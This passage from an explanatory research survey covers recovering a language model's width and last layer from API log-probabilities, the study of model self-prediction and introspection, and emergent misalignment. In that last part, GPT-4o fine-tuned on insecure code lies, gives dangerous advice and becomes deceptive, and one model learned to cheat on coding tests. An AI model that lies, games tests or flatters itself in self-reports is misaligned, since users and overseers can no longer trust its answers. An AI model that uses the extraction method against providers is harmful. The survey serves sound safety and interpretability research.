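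| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Lyon | (2, 3) | 7 | 11 | −1 |

An outsider sees only the three columns of logits, but can work out that the third is three times the first minus twice the second. For "yes", that is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, and for "Lyon" it is 3 × 7 − 2 × 11 = −1. Three arbitrary columns of four numbers would almost never be related in this way. These columns are related because each is a weighted sum of the same two columns of W, (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, 3).

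The rank of a set of columns is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, and a thousand more prompts would not change it. For a real model, the rank of the stacked responses rises with each new response until it reaches d, then stops. The test needs more than d responses and scores for more than d tokens; otherwise the rank would stop rising for lack of data.

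APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from logits by an unknown constant in each response. Subtracting one token's log-probability from the others cancels this constant, as with log-odds. If "yes" is the reference token, the three responses become (−1, 1, 5), (2, 3, 10) and (−7, −3, −5), and the third is still three times the first minus twice the second.

Real models round their numbers, so no response is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore compute the singular values of the stacked responses, which measure how far the responses spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The values drop from substantial to close to zero, and the number of values before the drop is the model's width.

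### The two measurements of 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) first tested the method on six open models. For five of them, the estimate was within one dimension of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model's activations use only 757 dimensions. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model uses, which can be fewer than its full width.

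OpenAI then gave the team permission to test five of its commercial models. The team found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and OpenAI confirmed all three. The team also recovered the whole unembedding matrix for ada and for babbage, apart from an ambiguity that the next part explains. The queries cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage.

The researchers also measured the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the figures, and the researchers did not publish them at its request. The abstract estimates that recovering the full matrix of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000, but that is for the "instruct" version, and the estimate for the chat version was $8,000. The paper is inconsistent about which models the team recovered the full layer from. The main text says the recovery worked on all five models, while a note to the results says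 the team did not attempt it on the three newer ones, to protect the weights. The note is more specific, so it is safest to count only ada and babbage.

A second team did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). They collected nearly 6,000 responses in February 2024 and found the drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They treated this as an upper limit and guessed that the true width was 4,096, arguing that widths are traditionally powers of two and that corrupted responses could only raise the estimate. For example, 504 corrupted responses would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

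The upper limit is better supported than the guess of 4,096. OpenAI has not always used powers of two, since Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. A width of 4,608 (nine times 512) would fit the raw measurement without any corrupted responses. Based on the same guess, Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known transformers of width 4,096 are about that size. They add that the total number of parameters could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for any one token.

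### What the last layer leaves out

The recovered matrix is not quite W. Suppose the rows of W in the example were (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 5) instead, and the first prompt's activation were (1, 1) instead of (2, 1). The logits would still be 2, 1, 3 and 7. In general, for any invertible d × d matrix G,

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

so a model with the matrix WG and activations G⁻¹h gives exactly the same answers to every prompt. The scores alone cannot tell an outsider which of these models is the real one. When Carlini and colleagues compared their matrices with OpenAI's, they first had to find the G that lined the two up.

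The recovered matrix shows which d-dimensional subspace the logits occupy, but not the angles between token vectors inside the model. The rows for "yes" and "no" are perpendicular in the original example, but 45 degrees apart in the alternative.

Most transformers normalise the activation just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere, and W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Someone who can fit that ellipsoid can narrow W down further, recovering it up to a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that nobody can do better with logits alone, because rotating every final activation and applying the opposite rotation to W leaves every output unchanged.

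Fitting the ellipsoid is much harder than finding the rank, because the number of responses required grows with the square of the width. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a rough extrapolation suggests that fitting the ellipsoid to those responses would take thousands of years. The paper reports a successful fit for a model with 1 million parameters.

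Even a perfect copy of W would not include a list of features. Each row corresponds to a token, so W shows which direction raises the score of "Lyon", but it does not identify a direction for "this text is about France" or for refusal. A researcher would have to find such a direction by training a probe on labelled prompts. This is possible in principle, because full logits together with the recovered matrix give the final activation up to the same unknown G. A linear probe works equally well on the transformed activation, since its trained weights compensate for G.

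*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes did better than chance with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 examples. The last layer's top logits also contained information similar to that in values read from across all the layers, when the number of values was the same. Access to log-probabilities is therefore more revealing than the recovered matrix alone would suggest. These results concern information still present at the end of the computation and don't show how earlier layers produced it.

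The layers before the last are much harder to reach. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to these layers, because they are nonlinear. Khilar built a toy model to show that a model's outputs may not contain enough information to determine its weights. The toy model's activations had 64 entries, but its inputs varied along only 8 dimensions, and its MLP had 32 neurons. Of the 2,048 weights in the first half of that MLP, 1,792 could change without affecting any output, because they acted only on directions along which the inputs never varied. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also had no effect, so it was impossible to determine even the MLP's size from the outputs.

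The toy model exaggerates the problem if a real model's inputs use more of the available directions, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models to future work. The same experiments also found one sign of the layer below. For a toy model of this kind, the rank test gave 40, while a method that estimates the dimension of a curved surface gave 7 or 8, close to the true 8. One can infer from the mismatch that something nonlinear had bent the activations, but not what it computed.

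### How OpenAI and Google responded

Both measurements used the log-probabilities that OpenAI's API returned for the most likely tokens, and logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of tokens the customer chooses. At the time, the bias also changed the returned log-probabilities, which made it possible to learn the scores of tokens outside the top five. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and report that OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive.

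OpenAI's customers noticed the change. A user in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that after 3 March 2024 the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, gives nearly the same date and adds that the API could now return the top 20 tokens instead of the top five. Twenty scores are useful for measuring a model's confidence but far too few for the rank test, which needs scores for the same thousands of tokens in every response.

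Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can use logit bias to recover the logits even if the API hides log-probabilities altogether, though at about ten times the cost. OpenAI still documents logit bias, but its *Create chat completion* reference page warns that newer reasoning models may not accept the same settings as other models.

Access has narrowed further with reasoning models. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the loss of log-probabilities began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-6 Astra still doesn't return them.

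Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities as of late 2025. That claim was probably too strong, because *What do your logits know?* also lists Google's Gemini. None of these studies reports the width of a GPT-4, GPT-5 or GPT-6 model.

Carlini and colleagues suggest several defences, including one that fakes the width by adding extra dimensions filled with noise to the last layer. They used it to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, look like a model with 1,024. OpenAI's confirmation rules out such a disguise for the 2024 figures, but an outsider measuring a model in future without the developer's help could not rule it out.

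### Checking which model produced an output

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should continue to allow this, because customers could use it to check which model they were paying for. Different models produce logits in different subspaces, even when they have the same width. In the four-token example, the logit for "maybe" always equals the sum of those for "yes" and "no", and the logit for "Lyon" always equals twice "yes" plus three times "no". A response of (2, 1, 3, 6) breaks the second rule, so a different model must have produced it.

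They tested this on versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. An output from one version fitted only that version's subspace, and not those of the versions saved just before and after it. They proposed using the subspace to detect changes to a model. If a provider's scores change but the subspace stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the subspace changes too, the last layer has changed. A customer could also use the subspace to catch a company selling an open model under another name, unless the company had slightly retrained it.

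The ellipsoid gives a stricter test. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues simulated forgery by adjusting outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss to fit each other's subspaces. The outputs were still closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold a copy of a provider's ellipsoid and use it to settle disputes over whether the provider's model produced a harmful output. The third party would not need the rest of the weights, but the provider would have to release log-probabilities.

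Even the order of the tokens can be enough to identify a model. The four tokens in the example have 24 possible orders, but only 12 of them can occur, whatever the activation. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a single further training step, Pythia-70M could not have produced any of the 100 full rankings collected earlier. The paper also proves that constructing a matrix to match a given set of rankings is computationally intractable in the worst case, which makes this signature harder to forge than the ellipsoid.

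The test's drawback is that it needs a large part of the ranking. In the researchers' trial on a ranking from Olmo 3 8B, the test needed the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish that model from its chat-tuned version, while OpenAI's API has returned at most 20. Providers also have a reason to withhold full rankings, which would reveal an approximate copy of the model's last layer. Finlayson and colleagues propose releasing only as many places in the ranking as the model's width, which in their tests identified the model without revealing the layer. Their evidence comes only from open models.

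Methods that use ordinary text avoid these restrictions. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes classifiers that recognise a model from traits such as the length of its answers, the number of reasoning steps and whether the final answer is correct. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet". He recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have given them. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

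Parikh applied the test to 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting the models. All but four matched the model they were listed as. One of the four was serving Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, another matched the right model with its reasoning turned off, and the other two remain unexplained. The method works on current models and costs cents per endpoint, but it identifies a model by patterns in its output and gives no information about its width or activations.

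Parikh sent the same one-line question to two models and was billed for 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. This indicates that Grok's service adds a long text to the question before passing it to the model. Anyone who compares two models through their APIs may therefore also be comparing different prompts.

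## What answers and self-reports reveal

When an API returns no log-probabilities, outsiders can study only the model's answers. Researchers ask a model to predict its own behaviour, choose between outcomes or rate how a loss would feel, and treat a consistent pattern in the answers as a sign of an internal state that produces it.

How much an accurate self-report reveals depends on which other explanations researchers can rule out. Suppose a chat model claims that it would never abandon a correct answer under user pressure, and tests show that it hardly ever does. The model may have information about its own tendencies. Or it may have learned from its training text that AI assistants are supposed to hold firm, and any other model trained on similar text could have made the same prediction. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes comparing the model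 with another that has the same external information. If the first model has privileged access to its internal state, it should report on that state better than the second.

### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model about a property of an answer it had not yet given, such as the second letter of the word it would use to continue a list of animals. If the model continues the actual list with "bear", the correct prediction is "e".

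In one pairing, the researchers fine-tuned Llama and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then tested how well each predicted Llama's behaviour on new kinds of task, without letting them write out any reasoning. If the examples contained everything that helps to predict Llama, GPT-4o should have done at least as well, since it was the stronger model. But Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. When both models were trained to predict GPT-4o instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama scored 36.6%, so the advantage was not just a matter of one model being better at such questions. Extra training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving at 35.2%, after about 10,000 examples.

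The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about how it would answer hypothetically. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

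Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself: it computes the answer it would give, then the second letter of that answer, all before producing a token. The privileged information would then be the model's own weights, which the other model does not have. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long text they would write, such as the name of a story's main character. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it (74.5% for Llama, 76.5% for GPT-4o).

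In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation counts as privileged access but not as introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to have a representation of its own internal states. They point out that a model also reads its own activations when it classifies the sentiment of a review, which nobody calls introspection.

### Is a model just most similar to itself?

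A model may predict itself best simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in 21 open models, including some trained in the same way from different random starting weights.

The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, S1 and S2, directly from its probabilities:

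direct preference = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

Song and colleagues also asked the model which sentence was better English and took the log-odds of its two possible answers. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage after accounting for similarity between models, either for grammar or in a second experiment on predicting words. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25.

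These models had not been trained to predict their own behavior, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently. So the result weakens the case for reading the 2024 experiment as evidence of introspection, but does not refute the experiment. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is mainly about injecting concepts into Claude's activations, but it also discusses self-prediction. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but finds no evidence in these results that they are aware of their own processing.

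*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports another attempt, which trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how their own answers would change if the prompt were different, and on the same kind of claims about each other's answers. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. However, both models are small, and GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the 2024 experiment, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

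A model may report its activations correctly without having access to them. In earlier experiments, other researchers sorted prompts into two groups according to Llama's activations, and Llama learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before any layer processes them, and it did at least as well as Llama. When they replaced the groups with ones based on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the prompt's meaning, Llama did only slightly better than if it had always guessed the larger group.

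### Self-knowledge in newer models

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested general tendencies instead of single answers. They used nine evaluations and nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. They checked whether various predictions identified the subjects where this happened most. The table gives the average correlation across the evaluations.

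| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| Its estimate for AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| Its estimate for itself, from the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its estimate for AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, from the exact test questions | +0.35 |
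| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The models did at least as well when the question was not about them. Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this, because most of the reliably measurable variation in the evaluations of agents following a company's policy was specific to the model. The models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. For harmful behaviours, their estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The frontier models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge over the smaller ones.

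Blandfort and Pawar suggest a way to reconcile this with the 2024 experiment. A model computes its answer to a prompt when it processes that prompt, so fine-tuning can teach it to report a property of the answer. But it never computes how often it would give in across hundreds of prompts, so it may have no internal representation of that rate to draw on. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on activations.

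There is also more favourable evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied explanations of particular decisions. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first model's decision about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

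gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because the rise covers 0.09 of the 0.30 gap to perfect accuracy. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The researchers then replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations gave larger gains than the replacements, by 4.3 points for the GPT-5 family, 2.7 for Gemini 3 and 2.3 for Claude 4.5.

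The comparison is open to the same objection about similarity because it left out models from the same family, whose explanations might have worked just as well. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

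*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also claims, based on a new benchmark, that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour. Overall, the evidence supports a modest advantage for some specific answers and very little advantage for broad statements such as "I would not deceive a user".

### Preferences inferred from choices

Researchers can study a model's values by repeatedly asking it to choose between two outcomes, rather than asking it to describe those values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a utility function that fits such choices, one that scores each outcome so that the model tends to choose the higher-scoring one. They concluded that more capable models make more coherent choices in this sense.

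In a simple version of coherence, the log-odds of choosing one outcome over another equal the difference between their utilities. If A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the model should choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time. The first two percentages determine the third, so a researcher can test the prediction. If the model usually preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities would fit.

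One objection is that a model's choices can shift with the order and wording of the options. Suppose a model's real preference for A over B is 0.5 in log-odds, and listing an option first adds 1 to its log-odds. The model will usually choose A when A comes first (log-odds of 1.5) and B when B comes first (log-odds of −0.5 for A). Averaging the two orders recovers the 0.5, provided that the effect of coming first is constant. Song and colleagues swapped the order in their forced-choice questions, as did Blandfort and Pawar in theirs. Wording is harder to correct for because a question has no single opposite phrasing that would cancel the effect.

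A good fit also does not show that the model stores utilities anywhere in its activations. A model that follows a simple rule such as "save more people", or that reproduces a ranking common in its training text, would make consistent choices too. The utility function summarises the choices and predicts new ones of the same kind. Blandfort and Pawar cite studies with conflicting evidence on whether it also predicts what the model does when it acts.

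### Ratings of gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, show how much the form of a question can matter. They asked nine chat models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted a curve to the ratings for gains, and another of the same form for losses:

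size of rating = β × amount^ρ

Doubling the amount doubles the rating if ρ is 1, but raises it by only 15% if ρ is 0.2. When each amount came in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37 for every model, so even small sums produced strong ratings. Most models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom.

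When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 were given all the amounts in one prompt instead of separate prompts, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money, with ρ between 0.87 and 0.98. The stronger response to gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed in Kimi. A version of the task about stock prices gave similar results. So the ratings from separate prompts do not reveal a fixed internal scale for money, at least in these two models.

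The models' ratings also did not reliably predict their choices between gambles and certain amounts better than the sums of money did. In those choices, the models gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of equal gains, compared with a standard estimate of 2.25 for people. The ratings show how a model turns amounts of money into language about feelings, which it could have learned from human writing. Marks and Vollberg say the ratings are not evidence that the models feel anything.

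### ChatGPT and the API are different systems

Most of these studies send their questions through an API rather than the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini website or app that most people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes for seven versions of these products on nine benchmarks. The researchers turned off memory, opened a new chat for every question, and sent the same prompt by both routes within seconds. They also disabled web search, except in Gemini, where they could only ask it not to search.

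Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Repeated runs agreed 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the websites. Some individual gaps were much larger:

- GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API on a test of whether a model sides with the user in a personal dispute even when the roles are reversed.
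- On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it on the website, by 90.8% to 93.9%.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's behaviour through the API and on the website in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and people graded ChatGPT's replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed more of it on the website, though the difference was smaller. API results therefore cannot be converted to website results by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

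Hidden system prompts are one possible cause, because they can change the activations even if the weights and the user's text are identical. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding publicly circulating copies of the system prompts to their API requests. The answers became about as inconsistent as those on the websites, but the average absolute accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning settings had little effect.

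A provider may also route requests to different models under one product name. Suppose that 70% of requests go to a model that always gives in to pressure and 30% to one that never does. An outsider would measure a 70% tendency to give in, which describes neither model. Wang and colleagues could not rule out hidden routing or confirm that the website and the API were using the same weights. Their results show that the two services differ, but not that one set of weights behaves in two ways.

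Providers can also update a model without changing its name. When Kirgis and colleagues retested one API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A claim about "GPT-5" should therefore at least specify the date, the endpoint or app, and the settings.

### What behaviour can establish

Reliable success on a well-controlled behavioural test is enough to show that a system has a capacity, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o correctly predicted its own answers only 32.6% of the time, close to what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning raised this to 49.4%, but the scores do not show whether fine-tuning created the ability or brought out one that was already there.

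Researchers need a wider range of tests to establish a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users. They have to vary the wording, the order of the options and the length of the conversation, and the result applies only to the service tested. Within those limits, behavioural tests often provide better evidence than activations, because they measure the conduct people care about.

Behaviour cannot establish which representation produces an answer. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. It could detect tampering accurately without representing its own state. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas question presents the same problem. Testing more cities would not show whether Haiku works out the state first, because a model that had memorised the answer for each city would respond the same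 way. The evidence for that step came from changing Haiku's features. Outsiders can't do this to a closed model, so some measure a behaviour in the closed model and look for a corresponding direction in an open one.

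## Emergent misalignment studied from outside and inside GPT-4o

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations, while Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in small open-weight models.

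### Training GPT-4o through the API

Customers of the fine-tuning service upload example conversations and can query the resulting model, but never see its weights. Betley and colleagues uploaded 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a vulnerability. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the users in these examples never asked for insecure code and the assistant never warned them about it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

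GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which was meant to exclude gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. They selected the eight because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the fairer estimate of how far the misalignment had spread.

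GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned in a control where the training code was secure. In a second control, the users in the examples asked for the same vulnerable code for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. This control is more informative because the model still learns to write nearly the same code, but only the original examples suggest an author who hides flaws from the user.

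However, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the control's security-course examples did give misaligned answers when the test question also mentioned an educational purpose.

The main result has held up in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) and compared the insecure-code model with one trained on secure code. Misalignment was higher in the insecure-code model, by 13.4 percentage points on their test of 240 unfinished sentences and by 23.1 points on a test of deception.

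### Comparing GPT-4o's features before and after

Researchers with API access could show that the training data had changed GPT-4o's behaviour well beyond coding, but not what had changed inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated those internal changes at OpenAI, with full access to the model, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

They first showed that the effect did not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any area made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly could rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. The grader was stricter than the original one. It counted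 a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries. They had trained it on middle-layer activations from GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before chat training. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and used the same dictionary to break down both sets of activations. For each entry i, they calculated

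increase(i) = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

The averages covered every token except those in the system message. The subtraction is meaningful because the same dictionary is used for both models, so entry i is the same direction in each. But the dictionary may miss a feature that fine-tuning creates. Wang and colleagues expected this to matter little after such brief training, but suggested that longer training might require other tools.

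An entry can grow stronger without affecting the answers, so the researchers used steering to test the 1,000 entries with the largest increases. They added each entry's decoder direction to the original GPT-4o at every token and looked for entries that produced misaligned answers. They then adjusted the steering strength for each promising entry so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten entries with the strongest effect. Finally, they interpreted these ten by reading the texts that activated each one most.

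### The toxic persona

The entry with the strongest effect was number 10, which had the tenth-largest average increase across nine misaligned models. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), particularly those that tell the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine entries respond to sarcasm, including one that is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

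Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The subtraction result is stronger evidence, because the researchers had selected the ten entries for their ability to cause misalignment in the original model. Neither test shows that fine-tuning causes misalignment only through this direction, and the other nine entries had similar effects.

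The increase in feature 10's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the ranking was based partly on the same models. A better test used training sets that mixed good and bad examples. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

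A single "evil" direction does not explain all the behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. The fine-tuned models also differed from one another, and no single feature produced the same mix of misbehaviour as any of them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with those characters' other habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives a 1% chance that the writer is a reckless character and a 99% chance that it is a careful assistant. The reckless character leaves a security flaw 90% of the time and the assistant 5%. One flawed answer multiplies the odds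 of the reckless character by 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises its probability to about 15%, and a second raises it to 77%. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both characters will supply it equally often, so the odds don't change. This fits the security-course control, although fine-tuning adjusts weights and does not literally perform this calculation.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, later examined the entries that had become weaker. It reports that the entry that weakened most is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In web text, it responds to clear, instructive explanations. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

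Many of the features that best restored alignment had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when the researchers subtracted them. OpenAI therefore suggests that the toxic features drive the misbehaviour and the assistant features protect against it. If so, fine-tuning causes misalignment in at least two ways, by strengthening toxic features and by weakening assistant features, and a search limited to features that grow stronger would miss the second.

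### How far more training reversed it

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a model trained on the insecure code by fine-tuning it again on good examples. After 35 steps of four examples each, secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. They report using 120 examples of secure code, although 35 × 4 is 140.

The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where every kind of misbehaviour decreased but some had not returned to the original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Health advice seems to have suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour more than the insecure coding itself.

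Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code they had been trained on, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

They found the same pattern when they mixed good and bad examples in one training set. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25.0% of the time when a system prompt asked for Python formatting. With 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%. Their good examples differed from OpenAI's, so their result doesn't refute the figures of 0.1% and 0.5%. But those figures come from tests without such cues, so they can't show that the misalignment is gone.

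The speed of the repair may also depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, largely because of differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### The same effect in small open models

Outsiders cannot run OpenAI's comparison on GPT-4o, so they need a model whose activations they can read. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that still produced emergent misalignment. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that these produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Wang and colleagues describe Turner's study as corroborating their own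 and say it covered models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

Turner and colleagues also reduced the change to the model. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction. In the smallest version, called rank 1, the correction is the product of two lists of numbers, b and a:

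W′ = W + b aᵀ

The correction takes the dot product of a with the incoming activation and adds that multiple of b to the output. A square matrix with 5,120 rows has about 26 million weights, but this correction has only 10,240. A rank-1 correction to one matrix was enough to cause broad misalignment, so the change that fine-tuning makes can be very simple.

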